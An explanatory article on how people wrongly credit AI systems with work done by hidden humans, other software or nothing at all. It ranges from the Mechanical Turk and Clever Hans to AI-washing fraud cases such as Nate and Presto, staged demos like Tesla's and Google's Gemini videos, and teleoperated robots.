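# Crediting AI systems with behaviour they did not produce

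## What it means to credit an AI system with something it did not do

An AI system is software, sometimes with a machine attached, that does work people associate with intelligence, such as answering questions, playing chess or keeping accounts. People who use or judge one mostly see its results, and can rarely tell from those alone what produced them. A clerk in another room may have typed the answer, or another program may have worked it out. Users, investors and scientists have given AI systems credit, or blame, for things those systems did not do. They have also made the opposite mistake of denying a working system credit for what it did.

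In the thin sense used here, a system did something if changing or removing its own processing, with everything else left as it was, would have changed the outcome. A thermostat that turns on the heating meets this standard. Philosophers often use "agency" to mean more than this, including intention or experience, but the thin sense does not imply consciousness. Anyone making such a claim does have to specify the system and the behaviour. Evaluators use the term "system under test" for the exact model, software and settings that a claim or score is about.

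Credit goes wrong in four main ways:

1. A hidden person acted. ScaleFactor, a startup, advertised AI that could replace small businesses' accountants. Dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, according to former employees cited by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*; US prosecutors later brought a case on similar lines over the shopping app Nate.
2. Another component acted. A chatbot gives the right product of two long numbers because the software around it passed the sum to a calculator. Engineers call that surrounding software (prompts, tools, memory, search, retries) the scaffold, or harness.
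3. The scoring rule rewarded nothing. A test passes any agent that leaves a customer's records undamaged, so an agent that does nothing at all, a null agent, passes too.
4. The system was off, absent or invented. A driver blames a crash on an assistance feature that the driver had never switched on. Such a system is inert: it could not have affected the outcome.

One case can fall under several of these. A 2024 comedy special was presented as the output of a program trained on the late George Carlin's work. After Carlin's estate threatened to sue, one of the creators admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. The case involved both a hidden human writer and a made-up machine comedian.

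### The assumption that the product works

When everyone assumes that the AI does the work, few people ask who did it. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption, and they argue that critics share it with sellers. They use the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that builds on a company's own marketing. Their example is research on disinformation that accepted the industry's claim that algorithms could steer purchases and votes. The product of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of many such fears, was "barely better than chance" at assigning people the right personality scores.

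Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from a database of more than 800 reported incidents and controversies to show how often the assumption fails. In each case, which dated from 2012 to 2021, the technology was claimed to be AI or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. The last group includes products sold as AI in which people make most of the decisions, which they describe as a common form of false claim.

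The collected cases show that such failures occur and come in many kinds. They cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because the database includes only failures that became public. The paper also calls worries about losing control of highly capable systems "extremely premature", a judgement about the systems of 2022 that is much less convincing now. Assuming that AI products do not work would now be at least as unsafe as assuming that they do, which is the assumption the paper criticises.

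Whether a product works is also separate from whether the AI inside it did the work. The company x.ai sold an automated assistant that scheduled meetings by email, but Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers were reviewing almost all the inbound messages. A customer who checked only whether the meetings got booked would not have noticed the human involvement.

### The Turk and Clever Hans

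The most famous case of a hidden operator is the Turk, a chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen showed to the court in Vienna in 1770. It stayed on show under several owners for 84 years. A chess master hidden in a cabinet controlled a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes seated at it, and played strong chess. Before a game, the presenter opened the cabinet's doors to show clockwork and what looked like a clear view through to the back, while the operator slid out of sight on a movable seat. Magnets in the chess pieces pulled on small magnets under the board, so the operator could follow the opponent's moves by candlelight. He made his own moves through a linkage to the figure's arm.

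Audiences tested the Turk for the wrong thing. Kempelen invited them to bring magnets and iron bars to see whether a lodestone drove it, and none did. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a true machine would play perfectly, and the Turk sometimes lost. He was right that a person was involved, but his reasoning was poor, since a machine can play badly. No spectator got to empty the cabinet and ask for another game. The Turk could also move a knight around the board so that it touched every square once, a puzzle that troubled good players. The operator did this by following a route marked on a pegboard, so he had not solved the puzzle either.

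The Turk is a simple case because it was a fraud. The horse Clever Hans is a more useful one because nobody seems to have been cheating. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, had taught him for years. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. He even answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out any secret signal. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. They believed they had also ruled out unintentional signs of the familiar kind. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though the commission had set out only to establish whether anyone was helping him on purpose.

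In October and November of that year, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that settled the matter. According to his book *Clever Hans*, the first set varied only whether the questioner knew the answer. In the number-card test, he held up a card so that only the horse could see it, then repeated the test with a card the questioner had seen. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no person knew the sum.

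| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The few successes in the middle column also needed explaining. Hans tended to tap three whatever the question, so he was sometimes right by luck. In the calendar test, he got 4 of 14 dates right, but his keeper was standing by and knew the weekday for those four. The keeper didn't know the weekdays for more remote dates, and Hans got those wrong.

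Pfungst next varied whether the horse could see the questioner, using blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans got 6 per cent right in the 35 tests where the questioner was certainly out of sight, and 89 per cent in the 56 where the questioner was visible. Hans wore the blinders in both sets of tests, which rules out the idea that they merely upset him.

An earlier attempt had used smaller blinders, and Hans often managed to peer round the edge. Of 108 tests, Pfungst could classify only 25 as unseen (24 per cent correct) and left 39 as undecided (72 per cent correct). Von Osten counted the undecided tests as unseen. Pooled that way, Hans scores about 53 per cent "without seeing" anyone, so the inadequate blinders produced results that wrongly suggested he could calculate, if erratically.

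After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head gave a tiny upward jerk, and Hans stopped. Questioners gave these cues without knowing it, and onlookers missed them even when watching closely. Pfungst tried to prove that the questioner moved first by timing the questioner with one stopwatch and the horse with another. The readings were good for two questioners and poor for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest; in one early series, every reading had the horse moving first.

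Pfungst got stronger proof by making the movements deliberately. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and waited until 14 to move, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests went the same way. Pfungst also found that Hans tapped the number the experimenter had in mind even when the experimenter did not ask the question aloud.

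Hans's performance collapsed in the tests where nobody knew the answer, although he could still have calculated it, because he had no cue to read. He still succeeded in the tests with no spoken question, where he could read cues but had no problem to calculate. The second arrangement is a negative control, a condition in which the claimed ability cannot operate, so any success must have another cause. Running both kinds of test guards against a wrong inference from either one, since a collapse might only mean that the experimenter had disturbed the subject.

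Hans the horse did something impressive when he noticed movements that a circus manager had missed. In the thin sense of agency, he deserves credit for watching people's heads, but not for doing arithmetic.

### Hidden operators as a research method

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to conceal a human operator. In a Wizard-of-Oz setup, a hidden person produces responses that users believe come from a machine, which lets designers study how people would treat a system that nobody can build yet. Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, describe the method as increasingly common in human-computer interaction research.

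Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz published a well-known early example in 1983. Their "listening typewriter" appeared to turn dictation into text, but a concealed typist did the typing. Murray, Arnott and colleagues report in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor* that Gould and his colleagues concluded people would probably be able to compose letters with such machines. This finding is about the people writing letters and does not credit any speech recogniser, because the experiment did not contain one.

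The operator's limits still shape what such a study finds. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987), in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines*, pointed out that a good typist types 60 to 70 words a minute, while unconstrained speech usually runs at 150 to 200. They replaced the typist with a shorthand operator, who listened through earphones in another room. This made the simulation far better than any recogniser they expected in the foreseeable future, so they planned to add deliberate errors. They also planned sessions with the operator in view, to find out how much the illusion changed people's behaviour.

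J. F. Kelley took the method a step further by removing the operator. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes a calendar program that accepted typed English. Kelley first simulated all of the language processing from another room, then used the inputs collected that way to build a first version of the program. Fifteen people then used it. Kelley stepped in wherever it failed and expanded its dictionaries after each session, until it needed very little help. Kelley then tested the finished program on six new people with no assistance. It handled between 86 and 97 per cent of requests correctly, depending on which errors are counted. The top figure is based only on the 3 appointments out of 87 that were stored wrongly; the lower ones also include mistakes that users caught and those the program cleared up by asking.

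Kelley's participants did not know about the hidden experimenter, a concealment Kelley calls a "low-level deception". The experimenter made occasional spelling mistakes that no program would make, but nobody seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone. Users' sincere belief that they dealt with a machine is therefore weak evidence that they did.

Other researchers adopted the same plan. Good, Whiteside and colleagues had a hidden operator handle the commands that their software could not, aiming to need the operator less and less. Later researchers were often less strict about the method. Laurel Riek reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 24.1 per cent used the method iteratively. Only two studies (3.7 per cent) reported measuring the operator's errors, so readers of the others cannot tell how good the simulated robot was.

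The method becomes objectionable deception when somebody relies on the claim that the machine did the work. Kelley's readers knew about the hidden experimenter, and the published scores came from sessions without one. ScaleFactor's investors put in money on the claim that its AI worked. Planning to automate the work later does not remove this difference. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies seem to regard the hidden human workers as an interim step. Kelley's experimenter was also an interim step, but Kelley did not count the experimenter's work as the program's.

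Some cases depend on how much of the work people did. Amazon's Just Walk Out technology billed shoppers for what they took from the shelves, without a checkout. An anonymous source told the website The Information that as many as 700 human reviews were needed for every 1,000 transactions. Amazon disputes that account and says human reviewers are common wherever accuracy matters. The useful measure is the automation rate, the share of tasks a system completes without human intervention. If every review counts as intervention, the source's figure implies the rate could have been as low as 30 per cent. Amazon has declined to disclose numbers, so the dispute is unresolved.

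### The replacement test

All these cases call for the same check, which is to replace the supposed agent with something that cannot do the task, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour survives. If it survives in full, the supposed agent was not needed for it. The Turk's clockwork was already fake, so replacing it with other fake clockwork would not affect how well the machine played chess, whereas removing the chess master hidden inside would stop it from playing.

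Replacing Hans with a goat would stop the tapping, but that would not show that Hans could do arithmetic. The right replacement is an animal with his eyesight and training but no grasp of numbers. Pfungst had no such animal and got the same effect by taking away the problem instead. An evaluator of a language model can find a replacement more easily, by swapping the model for a program that returns random text and leaving the prompts, tools and scoring unchanged.

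Engineers use a similar test called ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system to measure what that part contributed. When tasks need several parts working together, the measured contributions can add up to more than the whole system achieved. Suppose a model with its scaffold solves 60 tasks out of 100, the model alone solves 10, and the scaffold with a dummy model solves none. Removing the scaffold lowers the score by 50 and replacing the model lowers it by 60, which adds up to 110 tasks when the whole system solved only 60. Fifty of those 60 tasks needed both parts, and replacing either part alone can't show how to divide the credit for them.

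Redundant parts cause the reverse problem. If either of two components could do the job alone, replacing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to have contributed. The remedy in both situations is to test combinations of parts as well as single parts. The number of runs grows quickly, since a system with five replaceable parts has 32 combinations.

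## Court cases over products run by hidden workers

A private company can keep outsiders away from its software, but a fraud case can make its internal messages and records public. In April 2025, US authorities filed two cases against Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate. The filings describe in unusual detail how hidden workers allegedly ran an AI product.

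Nate's selling point was a one-tap checkout. A user who found a pair of trainers on a shop's website would tap a button, and the app would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order. The company charged shoppers $1 per transaction, as The Information's *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* reported in June 2022.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Saniger raised over $42 million by misleading investors about how the app worked. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced a parallel criminal indictment in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Both authorities' claims about Nate are allegations, and Saniger, who has pleaded not guilty, is presumed innocent.

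### The allegations against Nate

When a user tapped the button, Nate allegedly sent the order to contractors, most of them in the Philippines, who typed the details into the retailer's website. Prosecutors say there were hundreds of these contractors, whose job title was "purchasing assistants". Saniger allegedly gave investors a different account. His pitch for the first funding round described Nate as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere".

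In February 2020, an employee of a prospective investor asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%", and was above 99 per cent on the sites that Nate's target customers used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. On 11 June 2021, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate's second funding round closed that month, after the company had sold about $34 million of shares. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares.

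Saniger did not answer the investor's question about human involvement. He instead gave a success rate for "the automation piece only", which excluded failures such as declined cards and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". He did not say how many real orders had gone through without a person. The SEC argues that his reply still implied that most purchases needed no human help. That kind of reply would have been harder to give if the investor had asked for the last thousand orders, marked to show which ones involved a person.

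Nate had some software. Prosecutors allege that Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it could never complete purchases consistently. In autumn 2021, with the holiday shopping season approaching, he allegedly told engineers to build "bots", simpler programs that could buy only from websites they had been prepared for. He had warned investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design.

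An automation rate measures how much of the work was done without people, but not which program did it. Once the bots were running, Nate could complete a significant portion of orders without manual work, so its rate would have risen well above zero. But the AI that investors had paid for would still have been doing none of the buying.

The exact share of manual work is also less certain than an automation rate of "essentially zero" suggests. The SEC variously describes "all", "virtually all" and "most" transactions before the bots as manual. Two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices told The Information that workers handled "a significant portion" of transactions in 2021, a year that includes the first months of the bots. All these accounts contradict a claim of 93 per cent automation, but they imply different automation rates.

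### How the app passed investors' checks

Before one venture fund invested in Nate, Saniger arranged for an employee of the fund to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to succeed. This was good evidence that Nate could deliver an order but no evidence of automation, because a contractor typing in the same details would have produced the same result. The fund put in $4 million in April 2020 and another $5.4 million the following year.

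Investors also watched live demonstrations, for which Saniger allegedly required engineers to be on standby so that any test purchase would go through. The SEC alleges that engineers and others completed the orders by hand, at Saniger's direction, while investors believed the app was doing it. Young companies normally have engineers at hand when they show a product, and this would be harmless if the engineers only restarted a crashed server.

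According to the complaint, Saniger also prepared for investors who might try the app again later without telling anyone. He gave engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed. The investors may have thought they were ordinary customers, but Nate could recognise them from their accounts. They needed to control what Nate knew about them, much as Pfungst had to control what Clever Hans's questioners knew.

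In October 2021, a deadly tropical storm struck the Philippines and disrupted the hidden workforce. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports, citing the indictment, that Nate opened a new call centre in Romania to handle the backlog. Saniger allegedly had staff put investors' transactions first to avoid making the investors suspicious.

This amounted to an accidental replacement test. The storm took away some of the workers but left the software in place, and orders piled up. If AI had been handling the checkouts, bad weather in the Philippines should have made little difference. The backlog shows that the service could not keep up without those workers, though not that people handled every order. It was still better evidence than the successful test purchase, but investors, who most needed it, would not have seen the delays if their orders were given priority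 as alleged.

Asking Nate's staff would not have helped investors much either, because most employees could have sincerely said that the AI worked. Saniger allegedly told the engineers working on automation not to report their progress to other employees. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he also restricted access to a dashboard that displayed the automation rate, calling the data a "trade secret".

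### Checks that would have exposed the workers

The most direct check was to look at that dashboard, which, if the allegations are right, showed a rate near zero before autumn 2021. A company can falsify its own dashboard, so a careful investor would also have traced a sample of orders through the underlying logs. Contractor invoices would have helped too, since a company that needs almost no human help has little reason to pay hundreds of people to enter orders.

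Investors could have timed Nate's orders without access to its systems by comparing when they tapped the button to order with the time on the retailer's confirmation email. Saniger allegedly told one fund that the average order took 10 seconds to process, and CBS News reports a promise of under three seconds. A shopper takes a minute or two to fill in a checkout form. The Information reported that Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the customer had tapped the button. A long delay would not prove that a person did the typing, because software can also leave orders in a queue, but it would have contradicted the 10-second claim and justified asking how Nate processed its orders.

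The timed orders also needed to come from people Nate could not recognise, using new accounts, email addresses and payment cards. Hiding the buyers' identities without timing the orders would not have been enough, because contractors also completed strangers' orders, but later. Placing matching orders from known and unknown accounts would have been better. If the investors' orders were regularly completed first, somebody was probably giving them special treatment.

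Even if a stranger's order went through quickly, the bots could have completed it. The remaining check is to buy from a shop whose website Nate had never handled before. The table shows the expected result of each check, depending on who or what was completing the orders.

| Check | People typing | Bots built for particular sites | AI as Nate described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary test purchase goes through | Yes | Yes, on a prepared site | Yes |
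| A stranger's order takes about 10 seconds | No | Possibly | Yes |
| An order on an unfamiliar site goes through | Yes | No | Yes |
| The dashboard shows a high automation rate | No | Yes | Yes |

An investor would need to run the second and third checks on the same orders. Otherwise, bots could pass the speed test on a familiar site while people pass the other test slowly. Neither bots nor people could easily complete a stranger's purchase from an unfamiliar shop in 10 seconds. One success might still be luck, so the investor would want a few dozen such orders from different shops.

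### The case against Saniger

Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's client memorandum, describes the two cases as they stood in mid-2026. Saniger, a citizen of both Spain and the United States, faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He waived extradition and was free on a $250,000 bond. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November 2026. The SEC's civil case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain, and the first conference in that case was due on 26 June.

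Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. A trial would let the defence challenge the government's account of the automation rate and show the messages surrounding those the SEC quotes. It could also test what counts as human help. After The Information published its report in 2022, Saniger allegedly maintained that Nate used people only for payment risks, labelling data, training the software and finishing purchases in "edge cases". Most AI companies employ people for some of these jobs. Whether his description was honest depends on how many purchases people finished.

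### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Stories of fake AI are easy to believe when the company involved has collapsed. Builder.ai, a London firm, advertised an AI called Natasha that would make building an app "as easy as ordering a pizza", according to BusinessCloud (2025). Investors including Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority put in more than $450 million. When the company became insolvent in May 2025, news sites and social media users spread the claim that 700 engineers in India had been posing as the AI.

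That claim appears to be false. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, disputed it in *The Pulse #137* (2025) after talking to several former Builder.ai engineers. They described a code generator the company had built on Anthropic's Claude and other language models. Orosz adds that having hundreds of developers simulate an AI would have been "silly" in 2024. His reasoning is sound, because by then a company could rent a model that wrote code in seconds, faster than any hidden team could type it. The former employees may want to defend their old work, but they were in a much better position to know than the people repeating the headline.

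An older accusation against the same company is better supported. In 2019, when the firm was called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported that it promoted itself as an AI-enabled app builder while relying mainly on human engineers, according to People Matters. Both reports can be right because they describe different years, and a company can begin with exaggerated claims and later adopt tools that work. The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, denies that Natasha had little or no automation, and BusinessCloud amended its article in October 2025 to include his denial.

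It is unclear from Orosz's account how much of each finished app came from the code generator and how much from the engineers. If Natasha got its code from Claude, customers who credited Builder.ai's own neural network with that code were crediting the wrong company's model.

Builder.ai's actual revenue for 2024 turned out to be about $50 million. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping* put the true figure far below what the company had reported earlier, and The Edge Singapore cites people who said the discovery helped lead lenders to seize most of its cash. This does not settle whether the company's software worked, because a business can overstate its sales either way.

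Combs's *Subpoenas issued before Builder.ai declared insolvency* (2025) reported that the US Attorney's office in Manhattan subpoenaed some current and former Builder.ai staff shortly before the insolvency. Laffaz's *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* noted that no charges had been reported from the American investigation. The Indian complaint is a separate case, about money laundering. Neither the complaint nor the subpoenas give any reason to revive the story of the 700 engineers.

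### Just Walk Out and Presto

Nate allegedly used people in place of the AI. The dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out is about why Amazon used human reviewers. Amazon replied in 2024 that its computer vision software produces the receipts. It said its staff label shopping data to improve the system and do not watch live video of shoppers to produce receipts.

Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 transactions could be compatible with that reply. If staff looked at recordings after customers had their receipts, they were training or auditing the software. If the software waited for a reviewer to decide whether a shopper had taken one yoghurt or two, the reviewer helped to produce the bill. A single visit might also need several reviews, so the 700 reviews might cover fewer than 700 transactions. Amazon could largely settle the matter by publishing how often a review came before the receipt and how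 often it changed the total.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. People Matters mentions a 2023 report in The Verge about a drive-through AI firm that relied largely on people in the Philippines. That firm was Presto. In January 2025, the SEC issued a settled order against the company that supports the claim of hidden workers. The agency found that Presto had said its product eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders still needed human intervention. It also found that for a time every unit Presto had installed used another company's speech recognition and that Presto had not disclosed this.

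Presto's investors were therefore wrong to credit all the work to its own software, since workers abroad did some of it and another firm's software did some. A restaurant manager whose orders came through correctly might not have cared about either. But how much of the work people do matters a great deal to an investor, because software can serve a thousand more restaurants at little extra cost, while a service that needs people for most orders has to hire more of them as it grows.

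### Enforcement against "AI washing"

Regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the term for false environmental claims. Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC is applying old fraud law to a new industry. In its 2018 case against the blood-testing company Theranos, for example, the SEC alleged that most samples went through modified commercial machines instead of the company's own analyser. The legal test is whether someone misled investors about something important to their decision, and it is the same whether a company secretly used other firms' machines or a call centre.

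Some of these outcomes are stronger evidence than others. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI they did not have. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Such a settlement shows that the agency had a case and that the firm preferred to pay, since fighting can cost more than the penalty. Presto's order was also settled, so its findings were not tested at trial.

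Kubient, an advertising company, sold an AI product called KAI that was meant to detect fake views of online advertisements. The SEC alleged that Kubient told investors how well KAI had performed on hundreds of millions of rows of data when the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in the criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

A jury verdict after a contested trial is also strong evidence, and prosecutors won one in 2026 over a related type of product. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a California jury found that Japheth Dillman had deceived investors by claiming that his company's automatic trading platform was operating. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a newer SEC suit over a supposed crypto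 trading platform, but the claims in that suit are still only allegations. The SEC alleges that more than 300 investors lost $12.5 million to a scheme that advertised AI trading signals that never existed.

### What court records can and cannot show

Court records are especially good evidence of what people knew. An investor who timed Nate's orders could have discovered that they were slow, but not whether Saniger knew why. If the Slack message of June 2021 is genuine and complete, an employee told him the automation rate while he was raising money on the claim that Nate was automated. The alleged VIP list also bears on intent, because it is hard to explain as an engineering measure. Court records also include dates, which matter when a product changes from manual work to bots within a few months.

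Court filings are selective, however. The SEC quotes only a few words of the Slack message, chosen to support its case, and a complaint need not include messages in which engineers reported progress. A court can also convict someone of misleading investors without measuring how much of the work the software did, since the difference between 0 and 20 per cent would hardly matter when the claim was 93 per cent.

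The cases also can't show how common hidden workers are. Nate reached court after a series of events, several of which might not have happened. People inside the company spoke to a reporter, the article made it impossible to raise more money, the company failed, and investors lost nearly everything. Charges followed almost three years after the article. Customers had little to complain about because they had received their trainers. If Nate's AI had started working in 2021, before anyone talked, the company's earlier claims might never have been exposed as false. A company that used hidden workers for a year and then replaced them with software would probably leave no public record of it.

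Lawsuit counts do not show how often companies misrepresent their AI. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Quinn Emanuel. Those suits cover many kinds of statements about AI, and nobody has a matching count of companies that made such statements honestly. The number of suits also depends on how closely people check companies' claims. In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). That scrutiny could produce more cases even if companies were becoming more honest.

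## Staged demonstrations and remotely operated robots

Nate's investors watched purchases happen live, although engineers allegedly completed them by hand. The maker of a recorded demonstration has even more control, and can choose which attempt to publish, prepare the room, cut out the waiting and keep people out of the shot.

Miller (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describes a year inside a robotics laboratory, where a humanoid robot failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. One night it succeeded, with a jittery motion, and this became one second of a demo video. Viewers would not see the failed attempts, or the engineers who had arranged the space around the robot's limits and guided its movements.

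Editing of this kind can make a rare success look routine. If each attempt is independent, a robot with a one-in-20 chance of success has a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one good take in 20 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 60. Someone who sees only the good take can't tell this robot from one that nearly always succeeds. The maker could fix that by stating the number of attempts.

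Using a prepared room is a different problem from using a hidden operator. If a robot can open a bottle only when it stands on a marked spot, the robot has still opened the bottle, and the mistake would be to expect it to do so in an ordinary kitchen. When a hidden operator controls the robot, the robot's software does not choose the movements.

### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X apparently driving itself through streets and along a highway in California. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted the video with the words "no human input at all".

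Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified about how his colleagues had made the video, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018. Claims Journal carried Reuters' account of the transcript in January 2023. The team had used 3D mapping on a route chosen in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in it, a test car hit a fence in the company's car park.

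This is strong evidence, because Elluswamy was a senior employee testifying against his employer's interest. It does not show that anyone steered during the published footage, so Musk's phrase may have been literally true of what viewers saw. But the video misled them about which system they were watching. When asked whether it showed how Autopilot performed in a production car at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." Buyers who credited the product on sale with that drive were crediting it with what a different system had done.

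Elluswamy's defence was that the team meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Carmakers do show concept cars that people don't expect to be on sale yet, but the caption also made a claim about the present, "The car is driving itself".

### Google's Gemini video

A Google video from December 2023 appeared to show the company's Gemini model chatting with a presenter while watching the presenter's hands. Google said in the video's description that it had shortened the responses. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the company then confirmed that the model had responded to still images and typed prompts, not live voice or video.

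| Scene | What the video appeared to show | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini hears a squeak and works out the material | A still of the duck, then text saying that it squeaks when squeezed |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball as the cups move | The ball's starting position and stills representing the swaps |
| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game | The rules of the game, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

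Google had explained much of this on the day of the release in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog that set out the prompts. Gemini described a picture of a closed fist as "a person knocking on a wooden door". It recognised rock, paper, scissors only when it was given all three hand positions together and the hint "it's a game". For the cups, Chen gave the model two worked examples before asking about a new swap, and admitted that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

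Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. That defence covers Gemini's words but not its apparent ability to follow a scene as it unfolded. Somebody at Google had already decided which moments mattered by picking the frames, and somebody had also put the squeak into text.

The model still deserved a good deal of credit, and viewers who decided that the whole performance was fake would also have been wrong. It used the pictures and examples to work out where the ball had gone. The Decoder (2023), which had called the video staged, concluded after a reply from one of Gemini's leaders that the model did have the underlying abilities for such a use.

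### How a remote operator controls a robot

In teleoperation, a person remotely controls a robot in real time. The operator usually wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. Handheld controllers or a motion-capture suit track the operator's hands and arms, and software turns their movements into target positions for the robot's joints. Some systems also send forces back, so the operator feels resistance when the robot grips something.

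Cheaper remote-control equipment does not let operators feel what the robot touches. Operators of Neo, a home robot from the company 1X, wear an ordinary Quest 3 headset, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. They probably have to judge by sight alone whether an object is soft or fragile, and their connection probably has some delay. As a result, the robot moves slowly and carefully, much as people expect a machine to move.

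A spectator can see a robot's arm move but not whether the command came from a person's controller or a program on the robot. The motors respond to the same kind of instruction in either case. Many robots also learn by imitating recordings of human operators, including their hesitations, which makes autonomous movement even harder to distinguish from remote operation.

Presenters can add to the confusion. At one conference, Miller watched a speaker ask his humanoid robot for a hug, and it embraced him. An operator in a headset was controlling it from just outside the audience's view. Asking aloud made it look as though the robot had understood the request, but the operator was the one responding to it.

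The NESS (2024), an American sceptics' site, distinguishes teleoperation from autonomy, where the robot's own software decides what to do in real time, and from pre-programmed movement, such as a fixed dance routine. It argues that walking can't be teleoperated with current technology, because a distant operator lacks the constant feedback needed to keep a robot balanced. The point about balance is fair, but a person can still decide where the robot goes. Miller saw a humanoid complete an obstacle course while two engineers steered it by keyboard and remote, though the robot's software may have placed its feet. Two more engineers held a frame around it in case it fell.

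### Tesla's Optimus robots

On 10 October 2024 Tesla held a party near Los Angeles to show a planned driverless taxi. Its humanoid robots, called Optimus, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that employees had overseen many of these interactions remotely. The robots could walk using their own AI. One of those people said Elon Musk had asked for the robots about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to prepare the software.

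Musk told the audience that Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn. He did not mention the robots' human operators during the webcast. One robot bartender told a guest that it was being "assisted by a human", presumably in the operator's own words. The help was therefore not strictly secret, but it was easy to miss. Gene Munster, a technology investor who attended, said he had been "fooled".

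Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that within a week Milan Kovac, a Tesla engineer on the project, wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent". Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted* adds that the robots walked and danced on their own. Tesla's account matches the anonymous ones on the main division of labour between robots and humans, so that much is fairly secure. But "to some extent" could mean anything from an occasional correction to control of every word and gesture at the bar.

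Some people had guessed from the robots' behaviour that humans were operating them. heise online's *We, Robots* noted that they answered without delay and moved very confidently in a dark room. Both were reasonable grounds for suspicion in 2024, but neither will remain so, because a quick spoken reply is no longer evidence of a human operator once software can give one.

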